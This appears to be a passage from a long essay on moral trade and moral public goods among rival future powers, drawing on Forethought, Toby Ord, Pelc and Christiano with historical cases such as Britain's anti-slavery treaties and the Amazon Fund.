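Forethought applies the idea to space. In its example, most people hold moral views close to common sense, and a flourishing Milky Way would give them nearly everything they want. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach, both groups get a future close to the best possible by their own standards.

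Suppose for simplicity that a million galaxies are within reach. Power A gets 99 per cent of what it wants if it holds the whole Milky Way, and 90 per cent if it holds half. All the other galaxies together could supply the last 1 per cent, in proportion to how many A holds. Power B has linear values and does not mind which galaxies it gets.

| Division | Power A achieves | Power B achieves |
|---|---|---|
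| Each takes half of every galaxy | 90.5% | 50% |
| A takes the Milky Way, and they split the rest | 99.5% | 50% |
| A takes the Milky Way, and B takes the rest | 99% | 99.9999% |

If the powers start by splitting every galaxy equally, both gain from moving to the last arrangement. B gives up its half of one galaxy, and A gives up its half of all the others.

If A already holds the whole Milky Way, it loses half a percentage point under the same arrangement. In Ord's framework, each side rejects any deal that is worse for it than the default, which is what would happen without a deal. B must therefore offer A something in return, and because B stands to gain almost half the cosmos, it can offer a lot. If A cares most about people alive today and B does not mind waiting, B could give A more of the resources that are available soon. It could also promise to keep its galaxies free of practices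 that A considers cruel. Forethought expects that even in a technologically mature society, people will still differ in their attitudes to risk and in their preferred timing, locations and kinds of star system.

The range of acceptable terms is very wide. A should accept anything worth more than half a percentage point to it, while B should be willing to give up most of its gain if it has to. Ord warns that hard bargaining can waste much of the available benefit.

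A party with linear values might end up with far more than its original share. Forethought compares this to a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He can buy most of them with a small fraction of the world's wealth because few other people want them as much. But if many parties have linear values, they will bid against one another. Forethought guesses that if one person in *N* is altruistic, about ten in *N* people with roughly linear preferences are altruists. With one altruist per thousand people and equal wealth, trade might raise the altruists' share of the distant galaxies from a thousandth to a hundredth. Most of the rest would go to people who want them for other reasons.

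A's modest demands may not last, either. Forethought points out that people who bargain today might settle for goods that satisfy them quickly. Once they are very rich and have those goods, their remaining wants may be linear, which would make them much harder to buy out. This is one reason to consider making deals before anyone knows the outcome, which the section on agreements discusses.

### Goods that serve two views at once

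When every party has linear values, no party has galaxies to spare, but they can still gain by finding a hybrid good, something that scores well on two or more moral views at once. Forethought imagines one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. The two groups could pool their resources to create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise.

Suppose *N* parties hold equal shares of all resources. Working alone, each achieves 1/*N* of the maximum possible on its own view. If they pool everything to make a hybrid good, each achieves the same fraction *h* of that maximum. Pooling therefore multiplies each party's result by *hN*, so it beats working alone only if *h* is greater than 1/*N*. Since *h* cannot be more than 1, two parties can at most double what they achieve. If their hybrid achieves 80 per cent of the maximum on both views, each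 party goes from 50 per cent to 80, but if it achieves only 40 per cent, both would do better working alone.

Five parties need a score of only 20 per cent, and could in principle gain up to fivefold. But a good that must satisfy five views is likely to score lower on each.

For both to gain, unequal parties may have to pool only part of their resources. Suppose one power holds 70 per cent of resources and another 30, and their hybrid scores 60 per cent on both views. If they pooled everything, the larger power would fall from 70 to 60. If each contributes 30, the hybrid gives each of them 36. The smaller power then rises from 30 to 36, and the larger rises from 70 to 76 because it keeps 40 to use as it likes.

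A hybrid can also help when it suits one view much better than the other. Suppose two powers are equal and a hybrid scores 90 per cent on the first power's view and 40 per cent on the second's. If they devote 80 per cent of all resources to the hybrid and leave the rest to the second power, the outcome scores 72 per cent on the first view and 52 per cent on the second. Both powers do better than the 50 per cent they would get from an equal split. With linear values, some such mixture can beat a split whenever the hybrid's two scores add up to more than 100 per cent.

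Two moral views are resource-compatible if the same resources can satisfy both almost fully, which means *h* is close to 1. The holders of these views need not value each other's goals. A hedonist who sees no value in wisdom still loses very little if making beings wise uses little of the matter and energy that could have produced more bliss. If each being has to spend half its computing power on wisdom and half on bliss, the parties are still dividing the resources, only within each being, and *h* is about one half.

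Forethought doubts that many linear views are resource-compatible. If each view's ideal is a very specific arrangement of matter, a compromise is unlikely to come close to both ideals. Even two classical utilitarians, who agree that only pleasure and suffering matter, could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Each might then regard the other's ideal world as mostly wasted.

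Views that look alike may therefore leave little room for trade. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both think worship is supremely important, but they worship different gods and neither accepts worship of both. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia than with Bob, because she can protect forests for Claudia without giving up her own worship. By the same reasoning, two powers with almost the same ideology could find it harder to trade than two whose aims have little in common.

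### Trust, and what the other side would have done anyway

Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle. Each party needs what he calls factual trust, or confidence that the other is keeping its promise. Victoria cannot watch everything Paul eats the way a greengrocer's customer can inspect the apples. Pelc's model of two political donors shows why trust matters. Suppose each has $100 and values a dollar for his own party at 1, a dollar for the opposing party at −1, and a dollar for a shared charity at 0.4. If both give to their parties, the gifts cancel out and each scores 0. If both give to the charity, each scores 80. But if one secretly gives to his party instead, he scores 140 and his honest partner scores −60.

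If both sides valued party donations twice as much, an honest deal would still be worth 80 to each, but cheating would be worth 240 and the side that was cheated would lose 160. Stronger convictions do not reduce the gain from a deal that both sides keep, but they make cheating more tempting and being cheated more painful.

People can reduce the risk of cheating by checking on each other and ending the deal if one side stops complying, or by each depositing money that a cheat would forfeit. Ord observes that someone who thinks it is always wrong to break a promise may be a more reliable partner than a consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results and may feel obliged to break a promise that nobody can enforce.

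No court can enforce agreements between rival powers, but Forethought expects superintelligence to make binding contracts possible. If this is right, advanced AI could remove much of the problem of factual trust (whether each side will keep its part of a deal), provided that each power could verify the other's systems. AI representatives could also search for deals with very little effort.

Contracts do much less for what Ord calls counterfactual trust, or confidence that the other side would not have done the same thing without the deal. Paul might have been about to give up meat anyway, perhaps without knowing it. The longer a deal lasts, the harder it is to tell what each side would have done without it. In the example of the galaxies, A might never have settled the distant ones. B would then be giving something up for an outcome it could have had anyway, and A has good reason to exaggerate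 how much it wants the distant galaxies.

Payment can also encourage bad behaviour. Ord imagines someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He replies that if offers of payment clearly made things worse, people would stop making them. That would limit the damage, but everyone would also lose the gains from honest trades. A power that takes up a harmful activity so that others will pay it to stop is close to extortion, which a later section discusses.

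### Britain's payments to Portugal and Spain

States have sometimes paid other states to behave more morally. After Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, it tried to end other countries' slave trades. In an agreement of 21 January 1815, Britain promised £300,000 to settle claims for Portuguese ships that the British navy had detained on suspicion of illegal slave trading (The Gazette, *Convention between Great Britain and Portugal*).

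The two countries signed a further treaty the next day. In the *Treaty concerning the slave trade*, Portugal agreed to ban its subjects from buying slaves on the African coast north of the equator. In return, Britain cancelled the remaining payments on a £600,000 loan from 1809. In 1817 Portugal also agreed to let British warships search suspected slave ships, and the two countries set up joint courts to judge captured ships.

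In a treaty of September 1817, Spain agreed to ban the slave trade north of the equator on ratification, and everywhere from 30 May 1820 (UK Parliament, *Treaty between his Britannic Majesty and his Catholic Majesty*). Britain paid Spain £400,000 as compensation for ships already captured and for the losses that abolition would cause.

In Ord's terms these were mixed moral trades. Britain paid for what it regarded as a moral improvement, while Portugal and Spain gained mainly financially, although both also declared that they shared the moral aim. Those declarations raise the problem of counterfactual trust. Portugal had promised in 1810 to work towards gradual abolition, and Spain had promised in 1814 to consider how to act on Britain's wishes, so Britain may have paid partly for steps they would eventually have taken anyway.

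Naval force also affected the price. British warships had seized Portuguese and Spanish vessels before these agreements, and one stated aim of the Spanish treaty was to protect lawful slave ships from British cruisers. A deal can look better than the default because the buyer has already made the default worse. Sellers may then gladly accept the money and still be worse off than if the buyer had left them alone.

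However, British law limited the use of force. In *Le Louis* (1817), a British court ruled that a government had no right to search foreign ships in peacetime without their country's consent. Britain therefore needed a treaty with each country, according to *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012). The treaties came with concessions. Britain promised to protect Portuguese slave ships from interference when they traded south of the equator, so it accepted part of a trade it considered inhuman in order to stop the rest.

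Enforcement was poor. The treaties of 1817 let warships detain a vessel only if they found slaves on board, so they could not stop an empty ship on its way to collect them. Traders could also switch to the flag of a country that refused searches. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, report that the trade continued almost unabated, and that slavers shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. The trade ended only after Brazil in 1850 and Cuba in 1867 began to enforce their own bans, both under British coercion.

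Historians disagree about why the campaign against the slave trade succeeded. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, considers treaties, enforced at times by international courts, central to the success. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* emphasises politics within Brazil, where a ban of 1831 had failed, and argues that naval force was ineffective for long periods. The payments bought a legal right to search ships, but not compliance. Because Britain used money, treaties and force together, nobody can say what money alone would have achieved.

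The case is more useful as evidence of how much a state will sacrifice for a moral aim. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 British people died in the campaign and that it cost an average of 1.8 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. Most of the economic cost came from lost trade and higher sugar prices, while the diplomatic, legal and naval effort took only 0.05 per cent. Research by Gwee and Tan, described in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), found that principled opposition to slavery was the main factor behind parliamentary votes to keep the patrols, though other countries suspected that Britain's real aim was control of the seas.

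Kaufmann and Pape also stress that such sacrifices are rare. They trace this one to a religious campaign to reform British society, which gained influence because the two main parties were closely matched. If they are right, rival powers will seldom sacrifice much for moral aims abroad, and trades in which each side gives up little are a safer basis for optimism.

### Norway's payments for the Amazon

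Norway's support for the Amazon Fund comes closer to voluntary exchange. According to Pelc, Norway pays development money to Brazilian farmers, who agree not to turn rainforest into farmland. Both sides may value the forest for moral reasons, but Brazil is poorer and needs economic growth more urgently.

Suppose a farmer could earn 100 by clearing a piece of land but values the standing forest at 30. He will leave it alone for any payment above 70. If Norway values the same forest at 150, a payment of 100 makes the farmer 30 better off than clearing the land would, and Norway 50 better off. Pelc expects such trades to continue until the two sides place the same relative value on forest and development. The gains may therefore shrink as the poorer side grows richer. Two very wealthy powers with advanced AI could not rely on this source of trade, although they might still disagree about what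 the forest is worth.

Counterfactual trust matters here too, because payment achieves nothing if the farmer would have left the land alone anyway, and a landowner who hopes to be paid has a reason to announce plans to clear it. Pelc uses the fund to illustrate moral trade and does not measure how much forest it saved.

He also mentions a 1987 deal in which the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount and Bolivia agreed to protect part of its Amazon region. More than 140 similar swaps have followed. Pelc suggests that many modern trade agreements also contain moral trades, since rich countries offer market access in return for better labour or environmental standards. Critics see such clauses as protection for domestic industries against cheaper competition, and an outsider may find it hard to tell which motive is behind them.

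### Whether people would agree to such deals

Ord found a few real attempts at moral trade between citizens. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped thousands of people in different states swap votes. A supporter of Al Gore in a safe state could vote for the minor candidate Ralph Nader, while a Nader supporter in a swing state voted for Gore. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to pair donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before any trades happened.

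Pelc tested the same idea in two surveys. The first asked 2,244 Americans to imagine having $100 to give to a political cause and meeting Taylor, who wanted to give $100 to the opposing side. In the scenario, a mutual friend suggested that they both give to a charity instead, such as a children's hospital. Pelc randomly assigned each person a version about political parties or one about abortion. The deal was accepted by 86 per cent of people in the party version and 73 per cent in the abortion version.

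Pelc then tried to make the deal less attractive. He ran a second survey in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, with 2,139 respondents, all Democrats or Republicans. The money would go to public parks, which he expected people to care about less. About 83 per cent still accepted (78 per cent of strong partisans and 88 per cent of moderates). It made almost no difference whether the imaginary opponent was a moderate or a strong partisan.

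In the first survey, Pelc also asked people for their main reservation. Across both versions, a quarter said they did not trust Taylor to keep the deal, about 16 per cent said people should not make deals over moral or political beliefs, and 8 per cent said they would be betraying their own beliefs. That last figure was 4 per cent in the party version and 12 per cent in the abortion version.

Pelc had some people first read a short text explaining that members of Congress trade votes to pass each other's bills. He expected this to make moral trade seem normal, but it made people less willing to accept a trade. The effect was strongest among those who judge acts mainly by duties and rules, and it disappeared among those who judge mainly by consequences.

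Pelc also asked whether agreeing to a deal made people more tolerant of the other side. The effect in this draft was too small to be statistically significant, although the abstract of Pelc's *Moral Trade Under Polarization* is more hopeful.

These surveys show that most people do not reject the idea on principle, but they are much weaker evidence of what governments would do. No respondent gave up real money or had a chance to cheat, and the alternative was a cause that hardly anyone opposes. A government would also have to defend the deal to supporters and rivals at home, and the reaction to vote trading in Congress suggests that people may dislike such bargains more when politicians make them.

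### Refusals, bans and missing views

Some parties will refuse to bargain over moral questions, whatever they are offered. A person may believe that an act has moral worth only if someone does it for the right reason, so an act done for payment has none. Ord replies that societies already give people non-moral reasons to behave well, such as the threat of prison for murder, and few think this worthless. Someone who refuses to eat meat out of concern for animals should also see some value in other people eating less of it. A power could therefore refuse any deal that required it to do wrong and still accept many others. But if the disputed territory or practice is sacred to both sides, these other deals would not resolve the main conflict.

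Political division can also reduce the number of possible trades. Pelc points out that Rebecca and Christopher need a cause they both support, and that such causes become scarcer as every issue turns into a contest between the same two camps. Two hostile blocs might each come to oppose whatever the other supports. They could still agree to cut some wasteful spending, but they would have no shared cause to spend the savings on.

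Even willing parties need the freedom to carry out a trade. Forethought warns that if the world makes decisions by majority rule, a majority may ban things it cares little about but a minority values greatly. Suppose nine powers slightly dislike a project that a tenth considers the best possible use of its resources. Each of the nine would accept the project for a payment of 1, and it is worth 50 to the tenth. A simple vote would block the project, but if bargaining were allowed, the tenth power could pay the others 9 in total and be 41 better off. Votes can also be traded, as when an independent senator supports a government's bills in return for one policy she cares about. If a world order protected minorities' freedom to use their own resources, they would not have to rely on the chance to make such deals.

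Trade can also harm outsiders. Ord acknowledges that a deal may make the world worse by the standards of people who took no part in it, though he expects such harms to be smaller than the benefits if people of all moral views trade. For example, enslaved Africans had no say in the 1815 treaty, in which Britain agreed to leave alone ships carrying them from south of the equator. Two powers with advanced AI could similarly agree to tolerate each other's treatment of digital minds.

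Forethought is more optimistic about digital minds if at least some people with resources care about them. If most people are indifferent and treating digital minds better takes few resources, a minority who care can trade for it. If nobody with resources cares, nobody will offer that trade. Trade therefore serves the correct moral view, whatever it is, only if someone who holds it has something to trade. That is less likely when a few people control everything, even if they rule separate powers.

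Ord thinks moral trade is more likely to improve the world than to damage it, even by an objective standard that nobody fully understands, because people's moral views probably cluster around the truth. He adds that if those views were systematically wrong, education and willpower would make things worse too. But being close to the truth may not be enough if the correct view is linear and very specific about what is best. Forethought thinks trade would then probably lead to a future well short of the best possible one, even if nobody carried out any threats. Even a cause that every power values may go without support if none values it enough to support it alone.

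## Paying jointly for what many value a little

In economics, a public good is something people benefit from whether or not they help pay for it. A moral public good is one that many people value for moral reasons, but too little for any one of them to pay for it alone. Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help the poor if they knew everyone else would do the same. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the idea its current name in *Moral public goods* (2020) and illustrated it with a kingdom.

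### Nobles and peasants

The kingdom has a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, so the nobles together receive about 90 per cent of all income. Welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so an extra coin adds 10,000 times as much to a peasant's welfare as to a noble's. But each noble cares as much about himself as about all the peasants combined, and so a million times as much as about any one peasant.

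A noble who gives a peasant one coin loses, by his own standards, 100 times as much as he gains. If a tax takes one coin from every noble, he still loses only one coin, but the peasants receive 1,000, so his gain is ten times his loss. A noble can therefore refuse to give on his own and still vote for the tax.

The nobles' preferred tax rate is the one that makes their total income equal to the peasants' total income. If all the money goes to peasants, that rate is 45 per cent, and the nobles prefer any rate below 90 per cent to no tax. A reader's comment on *Moral public goods* gives a general formula for that upper limit as 1 − *k*/*r*, where *k* is the number of peasants per noble and *r* is how many times richer a noble is than a peasant. If each noble were only 1,000 times as rich as a peasant, the limit would be zero and the nobles would oppose any tax.

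A noble would give voluntarily only if he cared about peasants at least 100 times as much as he does now, but he would support a small tax even with a tenth of his current concern. These two levels of concern differ by a factor of 1,000, which is the number of nobles. When more people share the cost, a weaker concern is enough to justify paying.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to states. If people in rich countries care equally about themselves, their own country and the world, each government acting alone might send about 10 per cent of its redistribution abroad, although everyone would prefer a joint commitment to send 50 per cent. A reader objected that governments work together on pollution, infectious diseases and arms control but make little effort to cooperate on foreign aid, though he later acknowledged the World Bank and a shared aid target. People may care less about distant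 poverty than Christiano assumes. However, the lack of effort is weak evidence for this, because governments that did care might also leave others to pay.

### When joint payment is worthwhile

Suppose that *N* parties have one unit of resources each. A unit spent on the shared good is worth *m* times as much to each party as a unit spent on its own private good, and both values are linear. A party that spends its unit privately gets 1. If all *N* parties pay for the shared good instead, each gets *N* × *m*. Joint funding therefore pays only if

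*N* ≥ 1/*m*.

If exactly 1/*m* parties contribute, they break even. A party that contributes alone gives up 1 to gain *m*, so it will not do so voluntarily unless *m* is at least 1. Agreements matter for goods with *m* between 1/*N* and 1.

In an example from Forethought, a million people own a galaxy each. They can fill their galaxies with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values a thousandth as much as their own simulations. If everyone chooses civilisations, each person gets a million galaxies that are each worth a thousandth as much to them, and is 1,000 times better off than if everyone had chosen simulations.

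All the parties already want a moral public good, so adding parties who share that want increases the gain. A hybrid good, by contrast, is harder to find for many views than for two. An agreement to fund a moral public good is useful only when the parties' values partly overlap, because parties with completely different values have nothing to fund jointly and parties with identical values need no agreement.

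### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

Forethought illustrates the effect of sharing wealth with a world of 10 billion people and $100 trillion. A person's welfare is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*,

where *x* is what he spends on basics such as food and shelter, *y* is what he spends on simulations of himself, and *g* is what everyone together spends on the shared good. The results depend on who owns the money and whether they coordinate.

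| Who owns the $100 trillion | Basics | Simulations of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost all | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A single owner buys basics until another dollar of them adds less than 0.025 to his welfare, which happens at $400. He spends the rest on simulations, because a dollar of the shared good would add only 5 × 10⁻¹². Separate owners with $10,000 each likewise spend $400 on basics and $9,600 on simulations.

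If people coordinate, everyone else pays a dollar for each dollar that one person pays, so the shared good receives 10 billion dollars. This adds 0.05 to his welfare, twice as much as a dollar spent on simulations, and more than a dollar spent on basics once he has spent $100 on them. Each person's welfare rises from 260 to 505.

The private good in this example is worth 5 billion times as much as the shared one, so joint funding needs at least 5 billion people. If only 4 billion people coordinated, a dollar from each would add 0.02 to each person's welfare, compared with 0.05 from spending it on simulations, so they would keep buying simulations. If values are linear, people go from spending nothing on the shared good to spending nearly everything on it once their number passes the threshold. Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, and ratios of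 a few billion somewhat plausible.

### Free-riding and the limits of contracts

In the example with a million galaxies, everyone gains if everyone contributes, but each person would gain slightly more by leaving it to the others. If all of them use their galaxies for the shared good, each gets 1,000. If one person free-rides by keeping his galaxy for simulations, he gets almost 1,001, because he gains 1 and loses only a thousandth. If everyone free-rides, each gets 1.

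People have sometimes dealt with free-riding by charging for access. Harbour fees may once have paid for lighthouses, for example, because ships that entered the harbour benefited most from the light. Nobody can charge for a moral public good in this way, because a person who cares about distant poverty gets what he wants when poverty falls, even if he paid nothing.

A voluntary alternative is an assurance contract, in which people agree to pay only if enough others sign. If everyone must sign, nobody can free-ride, but one refusal ends the deal. Suppose each person independently has a 99 per cent chance of signing. A group of three will all sign 97 per cent of the time, but a group of a thousand will do so only about 0.004 per cent of the time.

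A lower requirement makes the contract less fragile but brings back free-riding, because a person may hope that enough others will sign without him. Forethought modelled a contract among 1,000 people that takes effect if 90 per cent sign. Each person values a dollar of the shared good at 1 per cent of a dollar of his private good, so a successful contract gives him about $9 of value for each $1 he contributes. In the equilibrium Forethought calculated, the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people and a value of 0.1 per cent, it succeeds 99 per cent of the time. At 0.001 per cent, it almost never succeeds, even though each signatory would still get $900 of value for $1.

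Paying people a small sum if the contract fails does not help much, because they can still hope to free-ride. Matching people's donations requires outside money, which usually means taxes. Forethought also cites a proof by Saijo and Yamato that certain kinds of voluntary scheme cannot guarantee that everyone contributes. The proof covers schemes in which people decide once. Forethought has spent less time on schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who has already paid.

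Advanced technology may make the problem worse. If people can change their own values, someone who expects a contract could make himself stop caring about the shared good. The organiser would then have no reason to include him, and the others would pay for something he used to want. But everyone has the same incentive, so the contract might lose all its signatories. The organiser could promise in advance to include everyone who had ever cared about the good, but people might try to change their values before he made that promise.

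For these reasons, Forethought favours spreading power widely while keeping one government, or a fairly small number of them, able to tax people for shared goods they vote for. Millions of independent polities would spread power just as widely, but nobody could make them contribute. Social pressure might work within communities of hundreds or thousands, but these may be too small. Under taxation, a minority may pay for things it doesn't value while the causes it favours go unfunded. The argument supports taxation within each power, but no one can tax rival powers, so they can fund things together only by agreement.

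Some philosophers think cooperation is possible even without contact. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argues that a large enough universe contains distant agents who make decisions in much the same way as people on Earth. A person who funds a shared good then has evidence that these agents do the same, although he cannot influence them. Forethought points out that this removes free-riding, since a person who keeps his money has evidence that the others keep theirs. Such evidence could give even a world dictator a reason to fund goods that he values only slightly. But he would have to accept a decision theory that counts it as a reason to act, and believe that enough agents with other private goals decide as he does. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) finds that the gains shrink as agents become less confident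 that others with different values exist, and that a subgroup can sometimes do better by leaving the compromise. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) suggests that agents' decisions may be much more closely correlated with those of agents who share their values. There would then be few partners with different private goals, and the gain could be small.

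### When values are not linear

The case for spreading power is weaker under some other kinds of values. Suppose that total resources are 100 and each party's welfare is the square root of its private spending plus the square root of everyone's total spending on the shared good. Forethought's formulas then give these results for one owner and for three equal ones:

| Owners | Spending on the shared good |
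|---|---|
| Three acting separately | 25 |
| One | 50 |
| Three who coordinate | 75 |

A single owner can satisfy his private wants more fully than three owners with a third of the resources each, so he starts spending on the shared good sooner. Dividing power among rivals who cannot cooperate therefore halves spending on that good. If they can cooperate, the benefit of funding it jointly outweighs the extra spending on three sets of private wants.

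A single owner may spend more on the shared good than several owners would, even if they coordinate, when each owner reaches a point where it wants nothing more for itself. Suppose each party wants one unit for itself and no more, but values that unit above anything joint funding could buy. If there are 100 units in total, one owner leaves 99 for the shared good and three owners leave 97. The difference is trivial with three powers but could be large with billions of people.

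People might also spend a fixed share of their resources on shared goods, whatever those goods cost. In that case, neither coordination nor the distribution of power matters. Forethought says this matches how people behave today, since they rarely give a much larger share of their income after learning that charities are more effective than they thought. The best available evidence therefore counts against the linear model's dramatic results. Forethought uses the model anyway because it expects linear wants to determine most of what very rich people spend.

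In every case Forethought checked, coordination increased spending on shared goods or left it unchanged. That is good only if the goods are worth having, and people might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively or to leave large parts of space empty. If nearly everyone will contribute to goods they all value, what they value in common may matter more than how altruistic they are.

### Three dictators and three democracies

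Three equal powers, each ruled by one person with linear values, will fund a shared good only if it is worth at least a third as much to each ruler as his own private good. Few moral concerns may be that strong. Forethought guesses that this ratio, *m*, is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between one millionth and 1. On that assumption, the shared good would be worth funding about 8 per cent of the time for three rulers and 50 per cent of the time for a thousand powerholders.

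Having few rulers can, however, remove the temptation to free-ride. Suppose *m* is 0.4. If two rulers paid without the third, they would get 0.8 each, less than the 1 they could get by spending privately. Each ruler therefore knows that the deal will fail without him, so he cannot free-ride. If *m* is 0.6, two rulers still gain by paying without the third, since they get 1.2 each. The third keeps his resources and gets 2.2, whereas he would have got only 1.8 by joining. Among a few powers, free-riding is thus a greater danger for goods that they value more.

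Now suppose that each power is a democracy in which 100 million voters have equal shares of its resources and different private wants. They all value the shared good a thousandth as much as their private goods. Three dictators with the same values would refuse to pool everything, because each would get only 0.003 units of value for every unit he gave up. But a voter who supports a national tax gets 100,000 times as much value as he gives up, even if the other two countries contribute nothing. A treaty between the three democracies could triple that, but each has ample reason to act without one.

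Both cases have three powers, but for funding within a power, *N* is the number of people who share control of its resources, provided they can tax themselves. *N* is one in each dictatorship and 100 million in each democracy. If one power is a democracy and the other two are dictatorships, the democracy may devote its third of the world's resources to the shared good while the dictators spend theirs on themselves.

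Voters may also prefer a cause that they share only with their compatriots. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values his private good at 1, his nation's benefit at 0.01 and a good that all humanity values at 0.0001. He can join a billion fellow nationalists or all 10 billion people. Joining the nationalists gives him ten times as much value, so he will choose the national cause.

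A state makes this choice easier, because it can already tax its citizens for national causes. Its voters then act much like a single party whose private good is national benefit. Three equal democracies that are all nationalist in this sense will jointly fund a universal good only if their citizens value it at least a third as much as the national one. In Forethought's example, citizens value it one hundredth as much, so even three very large democracies would not fund it. Broad democracy helps most when citizens want different things for themselves but share a concern that extends beyond their borders.

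### How many powerholders

Forethought's estimate of the best number of powerholders also depends on how likely it is that any of them holds the correct moral view. In its model, Forethought assumes that this view is linear and divides most people into three groups. "Bodhisattvas", named after the Buddhist ideal of someone who works for the good of all, want to fill the universe with flourishing beings of many kinds. "Rivals" also have linear values but want the same resources for incompatible purposes. "Easygoers" have diminishing values and care mostly about the Milky Way.

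If powerholders bid for space at an auction, the easygoers push up the price of nearby galaxies and leave the distant ones to the others. With *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals of equal wealth, the fraction of possible value that the future achieves is

*B*/(*B* + *R*).

If the two groups are equally common and the powerholders include at least one bodhisattva or rival, the average result is half of all possible value. Adding more people does not change this average but makes an extreme result less likely.

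A fourth group, "destroyers", would ruin everything if they could. They might set off a physical catastrophe that spreads through space, or start a race that wastes most of space's resources. The table shows the fraction of possible value expected under the model, assuming that there are one bodhisattva and one rival per 10,000 people and that a single destroyer reduces the total to zero.

| Powerholders | No destroyers | One destroyer per million people | One destroyer per 10,000 people |
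|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% | Under 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% | Under 0.01% |

Extra powerholders help at first because one of them may be a bodhisattva, but later they mainly increase the chance of a destroyer. Forethought does not know the rates of either, so it averages over a wide range of guesses. Adding powerholders stops helping at about 10,000 if the model includes destroyers, and somewhere between 100,000 and a million if it doesn't. The guess about *m* also implies that joint funding stops improving beyond a million. Forethought bases its range of 10,000 to a million on these results and on possible benefits to moral reflection, which the next section discusses.

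Forethought guesses that between 0.1 and 50 per cent of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10 to 50 per cent of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1 to 100 per cent of those who remain start with the right intuitions. Multiplying these figures gives anything from one bodhisattva in four people to one in a million. Forethought calls its rate for destroyers, between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million, a wild guess. If more than a tenth of powerholders are rivals, a few bodhisattvas will get little at auction, and joint funding is the better hope.

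The upper end of the range also depends on whether a single powerholder could destroy the galaxy, as a dictator might be able to but a voter could not. Three broad democracies could therefore have hundreds of millions of powerholders to provide bodhisattvas and pay for shared goods, but only three governments able to cause a catastrophe. This looks much better than the model suggests for a population of that size, as long as citizens have some freedom to use their share of resources as they choose and do not each control dangerous technology.

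A small group can be less diverse than its size suggests. Forethought warns that people who seize power together are likely to have more similar backgrounds and views than people picked at random. Ten officials from one government may be only slightly more likely than one to include someone with a rare moral view. Three dictators from different traditions could hold a wider range of views than a ruling group several times larger, though it is still very unlikely that any of them would hold a view shared by only one person in 10,000.

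## What rival societies could learn from one another

Forethought's estimates of the best number of powerholders mostly treat the powerholders' values as fixed. But values can change, and one argument for a multipolar world is that rivals can change one another's for the better. The philosopher John Stuart Mill made this argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought Europe owed its progress to the variety of its people and nations, who had taken many different paths and had failed to force one another onto a single one. The book *Moral Teleology* defends a related modern view, that certain mechanisms consistently push societies towards moral improvement when combined with the right institutions.

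### How rivals might improve one another

Mill wrote of "experiments of living", in which people try out different ways of life and others see how they turn out. If one country abolishes the death penalty and its murder rate does not rise, its neighbours gain evidence they could not have got from argument alone. But the results have to be visible. The Soviet government denied the famine of 1932–33, in which millions died, and some Western reporters repeated the denial. Observers also need a shared standard for judging the results. Nearly everyone agrees that a famine is a failure, but a society that treats animals cruelly can look like a success to neighbours who don't care about animals.

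Rival societies can learn things from each other's criticism that they would miss by only comparing results. Mill argued that a silenced opinion may be wholly or partly true, and that even a false one makes people remember why they hold the true one. A dictator can silence critics at home, but not another ruler or an exile under that ruler's protection. His subjects may still ignore the criticism, because it is easy to dismiss as propaganda when it comes from a rival.

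People can also leave. In 1685 Louis XIV ended the toleration of Protestants in France and forbade them to emigrate. Many fled anyway, and Brandenburg attracted thousands of them with tax exemptions, so France lost skilled workers to a rival. But the economist Albert Hirschman warned in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that departures can also weaken pressure for reform, since the people who would have complained most loudly are often the first to go.

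Finally, powers may compete for a good reputation, because it brings them allies, trade and prestige. This competition can improve a government's conduct before it changes anyone's beliefs. But it works only if the government needs the approval of people who care how it behaves, and a government can also gain a good reputation by only appearing to behave well.

### The Cold War and American segregation

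The best-known case of rivalry for reputation is the Cold War's effect on civil rights in the United States, which the legal historian Mary Dudziak describes in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000). The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the support of newly independent countries in Asia and Africa. Soviet propaganda made heavy use of American lynchings and segregation, and American diplomats reported that the stories were doing damage.

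In December 1952 the Justice Department filed a brief in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, telling the Supreme Court that racial discrimination supplied material for Communist propaganda. The court ruled against school segregation in May 1954, and within an hour the government's foreign radio service was broadcasting the news. When President Eisenhower sent troops to enforce desegregation in Little Rock in 1957, he told the country that its enemies were gloating over the incident.

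These records show that rivalry gave the federal government a reason to act against segregation, and that officials cited it in private as well as in public. They cannot show how fast segregation would have ended without the Cold War, because other forces were also working against it. Black Americans were organising on their own behalf, many had moved to northern cities where they could vote, and the war against Nazi Germany had discredited racism.

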